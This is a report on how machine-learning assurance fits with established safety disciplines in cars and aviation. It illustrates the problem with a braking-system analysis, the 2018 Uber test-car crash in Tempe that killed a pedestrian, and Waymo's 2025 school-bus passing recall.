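# Coordinating AI safety with human factors, software assurance and systems engineering

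## The safety disciplines and what machine learning changes

When a machine-learning component goes into a car, an aircraft, a hospital or a weapon, coordinating AI safety with the older safety disciplines means deciding which team checks what and who acts on the findings. In machine learning, engineers gather examples and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs fit them, so nobody writes out the rules by hand. AI assurance covers the activities that give justified confidence in such a component, from checks on the training data to monitoring in service. It is newer than the safety work already done at airlines, carmakers and hospitals, where safety staff have methods, paperwork and a vocabulary that go back decades.

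Differences in vocabulary cause trouble early, beginning with the word "hazard". In this report, it means a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as a car following another too closely, even if no crash results. That is close to the definition of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety whose lessons Dobbe (2022) applies to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. In US aviation, the federal rule *Safety Management Systems* (eCFR, 2015) uses the word more broadly, for any condition or object that could foreseeably contribute to an accident, including a flock of birds. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, is narrower and covers only hazards caused by a malfunction, as Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. Specialists from different backgrounds can therefore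 each report that they have listed all the hazards, and each be correct under their own definition.

### Five established parties

Organisations draw the lines differently, but a typical manufacturer or operator has something like this:

| Discipline | Its question | What it produces | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| System safety | How could the whole system, people included, come to harm someone, and what prevents it? | Hazard analyses, safety requirements, often the safety case | A safety manager with some independence from the designers |
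| Functional safety, with software assurance | Do the electronics and software work correctly or fail safely, and how sure are we? | Safety goals, reviews, test records, audits | A functional safety manager, and an assurance group outside the development team |
| Human factors | Can people actually do what the design leaves to them? | Task analyses, interface designs, workload tests, training needs | Specialists in the design or training department |
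| Systems engineering | What must each part do, and how do the parts fit? | Requirements, their allocation to parts, interface definitions | The lead systems engineer |
| Safety management system | Is the organisation keeping its risks under control? | Safety policy, risk assessments, incident reports, monitoring data | An accountable executive |

System safety has the widest scope. *System Safety*, by Fairley, Pyster and Squires, quotes a US military standard that aims for acceptable risk rather than zero risk throughout the system's life, within limits of cost, time and usefulness. According to Dobbe, Leveson's first lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A part can work exactly as intended and still injure someone, and an unreliable part can be harmless if something else catches its errors.

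Functional safety is the part of that work that depends on electrical, electronic and software functions. Software assurance is a neighbouring discipline, which NASA describes as a planned and systematic set of activities. Its rigour rises with the harm a failure could do. Under NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), software counts as safety-critical only when hazard analysis identifies it as such, for instance because the software could cause a hazard or controls one. Software assurance teams therefore need the system safety team's list of hazards before they can decide how closely to examine the software. The standard also distinguishes verification, which confirms that a product meets its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it serves its intended use.

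Human factors concerns the interactions between people and the other elements of a system, according to the definition adopted by HFES, the American professional society. One of its central tasks is function allocation, which means deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines in each mode of operation. Bad allocations can look sensible. At a 2024 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that automated its easy calls to save effort. The staff were left with only difficult calls, and their stress rose because they had lost the breaks the easy ones gave them.

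Systems engineers make sure the parts of a system work together. In INCOSE's *System and SE Definitions*, the parts of an engineered system can include people, services and processes as well as hardware. According to NASA, the systems engineer usually leads work on the concept of operations (a description of how people will use the system), defines the system's boundaries, allocates requirements to its parts and assesses the interfaces between them.

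A safety management system is more a standing arrangement than a discipline, and it covers the whole organisation rather than one product. The US aviation rule gives it four components: safety policy, risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion, which means training and communication. Safety assurance here means checking that risk controls work in daily operation, which is different from software assurance. An accountable executive controls the money and staff and keeps ultimate responsibility. Charter operators and aircraft manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply. The regulator, the FAA (2026), insists in its guidance that the system be part of the existing business structure rather than a separate or additional one, and the same advice would suit a new AI assurance team.

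### An automatic brake, from hazard to test

A conventional automatic brake shows how work passes between these people. A radar measures the gap to the car ahead, and when a hand-written rule detects that the gap is closing too fast, the system requests pressure from the brake control module. No part of this function is learned from data. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) applies the concept phase of ISO 26262, the stage before detailed design, to a braking system that accepts such requests.

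The team first checked the brake's functions for malfunctions and its control actions for any that would be unsafe in some situation, then merged the results into nine hazards for the whole vehicle. One is unintended deceleration, where the car brakes when it should not and the driver behind may have no time to react. The team gave this hazard the standard's most demanding grade, D, based on how bad the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could cope. They then wrote a safety goal, a requirement on the whole vehicle, to prevent unintended deceleration under all operating conditions.

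Systems engineering and functional safety meet in the next step, which divides the safety requirements among the system's parts. Becker and colleagues derived 198 functional safety requirements, 91 of them for the brake control module. Many address a failure identified in the analysis. For example, a short circuit or corrupted software parameters might cause the module to command too much pressure at the rear wheels, so it must check its critical signals and, if a check fails, move to a safe state within a set time and warn the driver.

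The study ends there, but a software team would go on to write a requirement, such as to compare the measured brake pressure with the requested pressure every ten milliseconds, and to cut electronic braking and light the warning lamp if the measured pressure is too high on three readings in a row. The form is typical, though the numbers are invented. A programmer turns the requirement into code. Software assurers then check that every requirement has corresponding code and a test, and that all the code traces back to a requirement.

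Becker and colleagues propose testing a car at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic, with the driver's foot off the brake and another vehicle system requesting braking. The testers then inject a fault, such as a simulated software error that builds up more pressure than the other system requested. The car passes if it detects the fault, brakes by the appropriate amount, drops to a reduced mode and alerts the driver. One of the reduced modes keeps the core braking functions and switches off extras such as automatic emergency braking. Human factors specialists help with the alert, since a driver who does not understand an amber lamp will keep expecting the car to brake by itself. Once the car is on the road, reports of odd braking go back to whoever keeps the hazard list, under the manufacturer's safety management arrangements.

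Requirements also pass from designers up to the system level. A derived requirement arises during design or analysis, not from the original needs, and designers must pass it up because it can bring hazards of its own. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of engineers who add fire suppression to an aircraft's electronics bay and must then ask what happens when the fire suppression fails.

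The documents produced along the way feed into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the brake, it would list the hazards and safety goals, show how the team refined each goal into requirements, and attach the evidence. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) lists test results, analyses and expert opinion among the acceptable kinds of evidence. The argument depends on tracing, the ability to follow any hazard down to the part that controls it, or to go from the part back to the hazard. *ATRIUM* (2020), a paper on designing car architectures under uncertainty, identifies tracing as the strength of ISO 26262.

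For an automated vehicle, the "stated setting" is its operational design domain, the conditions (places, weather, speeds, users) for which engineers designed the system and showed that it works. Evidence from one domain does not automatically apply to another. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told the National Academies workshop that the self-driving company Cruise had expanded to San Francisco without enough training on articulated buses.

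In aviation, the bottom of the chain, where software is checked against its requirements, has an excellent record. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to requirements that did not cover the hazards. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS, a flight-control function that could push the nose down. Its developers had not dealt properly with the likelihood and effects of a fault in a single sensor. Machine learning doesn't make it any easier to write requirements that cover the hazards, and it makes it harder to show that software meets its requirements.

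### What a learned component disturbs

A neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values set by training, could replace the radar rule. It would detect pedestrians in camera images and send a braking request. The brake, the hazard and the safety goal would stay the same.

Machine learning first weakens the written specification. Nobody can write down a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers use examples instead, and the training data replaces part of the specification. Salay and Czarnecki argue that it is a poor substitute. A specification covers every input of a given kind, possibly infinitely many, whereas a training set holds only the examples someone collected. Good results on those examples are weak evidence that the network will handle new ones, because training fitted the network to them. Dangerous situations are rare, so the data tends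 to contain few of them, and conditions can change after the data is collected. Systems engineers now have to write requirements for data (how many people in wheelchairs, how many at night in the rain), and software assurers have to examine a collection of images as critically as they once read a requirements document. Neither group traditionally did this, because the people who built the model were responsible for collecting data.

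Tracing fails at the same place. In the old brake, an assurer could point to the lines of code that met a given requirement. In the network, no identifiable group of values corresponds to "detect pedestrians in dark clothing", and an assurer learns nothing from reading the values one by one. Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure the effect on ISO 26262, which lists 83 software methods in the edition they studied. They judged which of its verification and testing methods would remain usable, counting a highly recommended method twice as heavily as a recommended one and averaging over the standard's four grades.

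| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can read the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but engineers cannot read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

The two researchers gave no figure for a component that lacks both, as a neural network for vision usually does. The percentages rest on their judgements about each method, so the overall pattern deserves more weight than the exact figures. Testing still works well as long as somebody can say what the right answer is, but inspection and code review mostly no longer apply.

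There are two broad ways to respond. Salay and Czarnecki propose partial specifications, which define as much of the component's behaviour as possible and leave the rest to examples. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that where engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, they add another for which strong assurance is possible, such as a guard that checks the first component's outputs while the system runs. A guard on the pedestrian detector might block hard braking that lasts beyond a second unless the radar also detects something. The guard is ordinary software with an ordinary requirement that an assurer can trace. But it will also block some braking that was right, and somebody at the system level has to decide how much of that is acceptable.

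A function can also cause a hazard without having a fault, because of a limit in what it can do, called a performance insufficiency. The network may miss a person carrying a mattress while every chip and every line of code works as intended. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) lists performance insufficiencies among the limitations of ISO 26262, along with foreseeable misuse by drivers. Conventional sensors have limits too, but learned perception makes the problem much larger because nobody can state in advance where the limits are. In 2016 a Tesla Model S running on its Autopilot feature drove into a tractor-trailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Dobbe recounts that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that Tesla had not designed the system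 to identify a truck crossing its path, and that the system could not do so. No part had malfunctioned in that respect, so a functional safety team working strictly to its remit could have found nothing to fix. System safety therefore has to deal with such hazards.

Retraining can also invalidate earlier safety tests. When a programmer changes ten lines of the old brake rule, an assurer can work out which requirements the change affects and repeat those tests. Retraining can shift the network's behaviour anywhere, including on images it used to handle well, so test results from the old model may not hold for the new one. At the National Academies workshop, Cummings called AI maintenance a major risk that organisations often overlook. Responsibility for this risk falls to the safety management system, with help from the systems engineers who control versions. The eCFR rule already requires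 aviation organisations to apply risk management when they revise an existing system, and to monitor the operating environment for changes. Read plainly, it would require a company that retrains every week to repeat hazard identification every week. A workable arrangement needs an agreed threshold for which changes count, set in advance by someone other than the team that wants to ship the update.

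Finally, machine learning affects the people who use it. Automation complacency is the decline in a person's monitoring of an automated system that usually works. David Bates of Harvard told the workshop that he feared humans would oversee AI less closely as its accuracy improved. A better model can therefore leave the person less ready for the errors that remain. In the Williston crash, investigators found that Tesla's design permitted the driver to rely too much on the automation and to disengage from driving for long periods. The IET, a British engineering institution, adds that when AI systems are proficient at routine tasks, people come to expect common sense from them, but the systems can falter on anything outside their training data. Too little trust also does harm. Banks observed that workers who dislike a badly suited AI tool may disengage or undermine the organisation, and a clinician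 who ignores every alert gets no benefit from the correct ones. Human factors specialists are responsible for this problem, but they often join after someone else has decided how to divide tasks between people and machines. Cummings described a case in which people could watch over autonomous vehicles but could not intervene in time to prevent a crash.

### Overlaps and gaps

With five parties and a newcomer, the division of labour can create overlaps, where two teams do the same analysis or give conflicting requirements, and gaps, where each team assumes that another has the task.

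The brake study contains a small overlap. Two analysts assessed the same situation, a car accelerating unintentionally at high speed, in heavy traffic, on a moderately bending road. They agreed on how severe the harm would be and how often the situation arises, but never reached consensus on whether a driver could control the car. One thought a driver normally could, and the other thought this difficult or impossible. In a car company, the second opinion might well come from human factors researchers with a driving simulator, and the designers would then have two answers to one question and possibly two requirements. Overlaps waste time, and NASA's software standard stresses coordination between the disciplines partly to "minimize duplication of effort". But overlaps are at least visible, because two documents give different answers.

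A gap can appear when the pedestrian network sends requests to the same brake. Becker and colleagues considered faults in transmitting a braking request to the control module, but not failures inside the other vehicle systems that might send a wrong request. Their safety goal on unintended deceleration accordingly covers braking that neither the driver nor another vehicle system requested, or braking harder than requested. This is a reasonable scope for a study of brakes. Suppose the vision team measures its network's accuracy on images and assumes the brake will reject unreasonable requests. If the network then mistakes a shadow for a child on a motorway, the control module receives a valid message and carries it out. The car stops abruptly, yet the brake team's safety goal is not violated and both teams' files are in order.

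US aviation law partly remedies this by requiring an organisation that identifies a hazard in its operating environment to notify any outside party that could address it. That duty begins only when somebody has identified the hazard. In the motorway case nobody would have done so unless a systems engineer had asked who is responsible for a well-formed but wrong request at the interface between camera and brake.

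## Uber's test-car crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car driving itself on a test route in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at a point with no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had added its own automated driving system. An ATG employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The fullest account is the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB had earlier investigated the Williston crash.

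Investigators found no mechanical defect, and the driving system recorded no sensor or system failure on the trip. The software followed ATG's design, which relied at several points on a person or a part that the software's designers did not control. ATG changed the relevant software within nine months, and another company later took over ATG, so the technical details describe a 2018 prototype, not today's automated cars.

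### The last six seconds

ATG's system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For instance, the software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary.

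Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification and predicted path | Response |
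|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar), not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object (by lidar), stationary | None; tracking starts afresh |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 44.8 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object; either stationary or moving along the next lane | None; tracking restarts at each switch |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, stationary | None; tracking restarts |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | None |
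| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly, but only because its route called for a right turn at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

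The NTSB does not specify which parts of the software were trained on data and which were written by hand. But unstable classification is a common weakness of machine perception, and the rule that discarded an object's track when its classification changed was a design decision. The path of a person walking steadily across a road is fairly easy to predict from her last few positions, however the software classifies her.

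ATG defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or braking that increased faster than 5 metres per second cubed (jerk). When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take control during that second, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system braked if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. ATG had not designed it to brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

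A rough calculation suggests that if the system had braked within ATG's limits from the moment it recognised the emergency, the car would still have hit Herzberg at a speed in the low or mid 30s (mph). The reduction is small because the jerk limit let the braking build up only slowly. Under the jerk limit of 20 that ATG adopted after the crash, the speed would have been under 25 mph. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore not have prevented the collision. The software had lost more time in the four seconds before the delay, when it kept restarting its track of a person it had already detected.

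### Why the car held back its brakes

ATG told investigators that it suppressed braking because it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would make an extreme manoeuvre to avoid something that was not there. This worry was reasonable. The brake study by Becker and colleagues gave its most demanding grade to unintended deceleration. ATG's own records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents with test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not say whether needless braking played a part in any of these, but the list would have given an engineer reason to be wary of sudden stops.

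Suppression reduced one hazard but left the operator to deal with another. She became the main countermeasure in an emergency, and ATG expected her to recognise the hazard and intervene by herself. This created a derived requirement, in the previous section's terms, that the operator notice a danger without any prompt and act within about a second. That requirement looks impossible to meet. The operator looked up about one second before the impact, and the NTSB concluded that by then she could not avoid the collision. She could have helped only by spotting Herzberg well before the software recognised the emergency, so ATG was relying on her most in the cases where its own system was slowest.

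The car, a Volvo XC90, also had a second automatic braking system, which Volvo marketed as City Safety. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists, and it warned the driver of a coming collision and braked if the driver did nothing. City Safety worked normally when a person drove the car, but ATG had it shut off whenever ATG's own system was in control, which Volvo had made possible. Both companies said this avoided two conflicts between the systems. The Volvo and ATG radars operated on the same frequencies and would probably have interfered with each other, and the brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems requested braking.

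Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done. Its engineers created 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles taken from the video. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. With no reaction from a driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

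The manufacturer produced these results under generous assumptions. The simulated sensors worked perfectly, and the simulated pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. City Safety's pedestrian function also worked only up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at 43 to 45 mph, at or just above that limit. Some independent support comes from Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, which drove a standard XC90 at the same speed towards a crash dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed markedly before hitting it. The NTSB said only that the Volvo system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. It concluded more firmly that ATG had removed a layer of protection without replacing all of its functions.

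### The operator

ATG required its operators to watch both the road and the system, keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency. They also had to record ("tag") unusual events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard.

The car was moving for 31.5 minutes on public roads before the crash, and footage from its inward-facing camera shows that the operator spent 34 percent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her own phone. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg on the next lap. In the nearly three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more. The last began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. Phone records show that her account was streaming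 a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at the time.

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other sat in the passenger seat, followed the system on a laptop and tagged events. In September and October 2017, ATG combined the two jobs. It called this an operational decision, made possible by the new tablet, that allowed it to put more test cars on the road. The operator in the crash had begun her training as an event tagger and switched to the single-operator role on 25 October 2017. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made tagging simpler. But a lone operator now had to look away from the road to use it, and had no colleague to notice a hazard or see that the operator was using a phone.

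ATG could monitor its operators through inward-facing video, and its managers said that they made random spot checks of it. They could not document how often, because they recorded a check only when they found a violation. They conceded that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no reprimands, and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

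Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It treated each case as a disciplinary matter, retraining nine operators and dismissing the other nine. The cases should have prompted a wider look. Because checks were sparse, a safety manager might have treated 18 violations as evidence of a problem with the job itself.

### Who was responsible for safety

ATG employed more than 1,000 people at five sites, including 254 vehicle operators in Tempe. It had no safety division, no safety manager dedicated to the risks of testing on public roads, and no formal safety plan. The head of operations also handled the safety manager's duties, but had no experience in safety management. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, based on the investigation's files, reports that ATG instead encouraged staff to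 follow Uber's core values, including "We have a bias for action and accountability".

Some people at ATG had identified the hazard that killed Herzberg. The training course taught operators to look out for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and used motorised dummies to rehearse it. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and ATG's cars had covered that route about 50,000 times. Yet the software had no goal for a pedestrian who crossed in the middle of a block. The training staff reasonably prepared operators for the hazard, but ATG had no shared list of hazards, with an owner, through which the engineers would have received it as a requirement on path prediction.

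The operator's role was shaped in much the same way, by separate decisions about software, staffing and training. The software engineers left emergencies to the operator, and the operations side assigned her the tagging. Nobody was responsible for checking what these tasks added up to, or whether a person could do them all for a whole shift. Because operations held the safety duties, the manager who gained from putting more cars on the road was also the person best placed to object to using a single operator.

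Responsibility was divided no better outside the company. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, oversees vehicles, while the states oversee drivers. Robert Sumwalt (2019), then NTSB chairman, pointed out in his Senate testimony, *Highly Automated Vehicles*, that this split fits a test car badly because it may be unclear whether the computer or the person is in control. NHTSA had only voluntary guidance for such cars. Arizona asked for a written statement only from companies that tested with nobody inside, so ATG never had to submit one. According to IEEE Spectrum, the state's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice.

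### Would each measure have passed review?

One way to test whether a task has fallen between disciplines is to imagine the relevant specialists reviewing each measure by their own standards. The NTSB did not do this, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from the facts it reported.

| Measure | Natural reviewer | Likely verdict | What the measure relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing braking for one second | Functional safety, software assurance | Pass | An operator who is already watching |
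| Switching off Volvo's braking | Systems engineering | Pass | ATG's system, or the operator, covering the same hazards |
| Restarting the track when the class changes; no goal for crossing midblock | AI assurance | Fail | Stable classification, or braking by something else |
| Replacing two operators with one | Human factors | Pass on tagging, fail on vigilance | Steady attention over a whole shift |
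| Training and a ban on phones | Training department | Pass | Somebody checking that operators comply |
| Spot checks of video | Safety management system | Fail | Nothing further; this was the last check |

A software assurer would have found that the suppression worked as specified and that the specification addressed a real hazard. A systems engineer would have found that switching off City Safety removed a conflict at the brake module. Legal staff would not have objected, because no federal standard required automatic emergency braking. Each reviewer would have been right within their own area and would have assumed that the operator covered the rest. Someone had to consider the two decisions together to see that, in an emergency the system recognised late, the car would do almost nothing unless the operator acted.

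But gaps between disciplines only partly explain the Tempe crash. Half of the entries in the table are failures, wholly or partly, by the standards of a single field. A competent human factors review would have questioned a job that consisted of watching a nearly reliable machine alone, because automation complacency was already well documented. A test of the software against the conditions on its own route would have included people crossing midblock. The simplest explanation for these failures is that nobody at ATG was responsible for this kind of review. Better coordination could not have helped there, because ATG first needed to appoint people to do the work.

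### Naming the operator first

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that ATG contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

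Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this order astonishing. Green, who has worked as an expert witness on human factors, agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis. He objects that the NTSB named the operator as the cause after writing that humans are very poor at monitoring automation and that ATG had not dealt with this. He suspects that "probable cause" is a term of art for the event closest in time to the crash, but argues that the NTSB then applied it inconsistently, since Herzberg's step into the car's path and the software's failure to identify her came just as close. Judging by who had the time, knowledge and resources to prevent the death, he puts both ATG and Herzberg well ahead of the operator. Consumer Reports (2019) made a related point on the day of the findings, quoting its head of car testing as saying that without effective driver monitoring any human in the car is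 "being set up to fail".

The NTSB's treatment of the operator has much in its favour. By law the agency doesn't assign fault, so its probable cause is not a verdict on blame. It also connected the operator's behaviour to her working conditions, calling her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. All six of its recommendations went to organisations, and none concerned the conduct of individual operators. Vigilance research also explains drifting attention better than it explains why a television programme was already playing before the car reached the public road, in breach of a rule the operator knew. She had made the same trip 73 times without trouble, and Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, suggested in his concurring statement that this was why she felt free to watch.

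Green also disputes that an attentive operator would have avoided the crash. The NTSB estimated that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The evidence for this is mixed. In a police re-enactment, an officer could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. The sight lines are stronger evidence, because the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with working streetlights and nothing blocking the view. An alert driver would probably have braked in time to avoid her or at least to hit her more slowly. An alert operator who had supervised a reliable machine for hours might have taken longer to respond, and two seconds, the low end of the NTSB's range, leaves little time for a slower response.

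The order of the causes matters because a company that reads only the first sentence of the finding will tighten its phone rule, and ATG already had one. Addressing the contributing factors means changing design and staffing, as ATG did.

### What changed afterwards

ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. ATG resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had removed the braking suppression, and the system would brake hard even if this could only make a crash less severe. The software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross midblock. ATG simulated the Tempe crash with the September 2018 version and reported that the car would have identified Herzberg at 88 metres and begun braking more than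 four seconds before the original impact. ATG ran the simulation itself, and its engineers already knew the crash in detail. ATG also reported that removing the suppression did not increase false alarms, but it had shown this only at speeds up to 25 mph.

City Safety now stayed on. Within nine months, the companies had overcome the two obstacles that had justified switching it off. ATG moved its radars to a different frequency, and engineers from both companies worked out which system should have priority when both signaled for emergency braking.

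ATG put a second person back in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. ATG limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and let any employee ask for testing to stop on safety grounds. It created a safety department, independent of the development and testing teams, and moved operator training there from operations. An experienced manager from aviation began building a safety management system, which ATG expected to take four to five years.

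The NTSB's most successful recommendation was that ATG finish that system. In an interview with Sumwalt published by Aurora, the self-driving company that acquired ATG, the interviewer noted that the NTSB had closed the item as "Exceeds Recommended Action", and Sumwalt agreed that this rating was rare. Aurora (2024) later committed to not launching driverless trucks until it had completed a safety case covering the trustworthiness of both the organisation and the technology.

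The recommendations to governments were less successful. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and to evaluate the assessments. At the time, 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. NHTSA (2020) declined, replying that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to advance transparency and safety. The lack of agreed measures was a difficulty that the NTSB had itself acknowledged for machine perception. But it was a weaker reason not to ask whether a company has a safety manager, or how it checks that its operators are watching the road.

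According to the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, both requests to NHTSA remain open with an "unacceptable" response. Two requests to Arizona, for a testing application with a risk plan and for experts to review it, are still awaiting a response. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists another request as closed in December 2020. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to tell its members about the crash and encourage similar reviews. Pennsylvania had already issued guidance in July 2018, which officials said the crash had significantly influenced. It asks companies testing above 25 mph to use a second operator or give a single operator enhanced training. The states still differ widely and have limited guidance from NHTSA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations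 for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025).

The NTSB has since raised the issue of disabled emergency braking in cars sold to the public. In 2026 it recommended that Ford require automatic emergency braking to be engaged in new vehicles with BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines under which all manufacturers would keep such safety functions on while the automation is running.

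## Waymo cars and stopped school buses in Austin, 2025–2026

Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had much of what Uber's test programme lacked in 2018. It monitored how its cars drove, and it had a Field Safety Committee and a Safety Board to decide what to do about problems. Its cars still passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal in every US state, and continued to do so after the company reported fixing the fault. Nobody was hurt in these incidents.

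Waymo's taxis have no human driver. When the software cannot resolve a question by itself, it can send the question to a person at a remote centre. In this process, called remote assistance, the person gives the car information or advice but does not drive it.

### The fault and the recall

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on its side, while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside a bus that was doing this. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and passed the stop arm on the other side. A television station broadcast video of the incident, and on 17 October the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only this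 incident, but with Waymo's cars driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that there had been others.

Waymo explained the fault in December, in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the old feature moved the car on. Waymo did not specify whether the prediction method was learned from data. Either way, a reviewer who tested only the new predictions could have missed the fault, because it appeared in a feature that nobody had changed.

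Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case, also on 22 September. In October its engineers traced the cause while investigating a rise in such events, and on 30 October the Field Safety Committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December the Safety Board decided on a recall after considering, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault. The last citation was on 14 November.

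This explanation probably does not cover every incident. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), but the August release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September. Any case from the spring or summer must have had another cause.

### Austin asks Waymo to stop at bus hours

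By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 cases since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were out, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. On 24 November Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), whether it had done so or planned to.

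Waymo refused. It said its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area". Wilkins' *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment".

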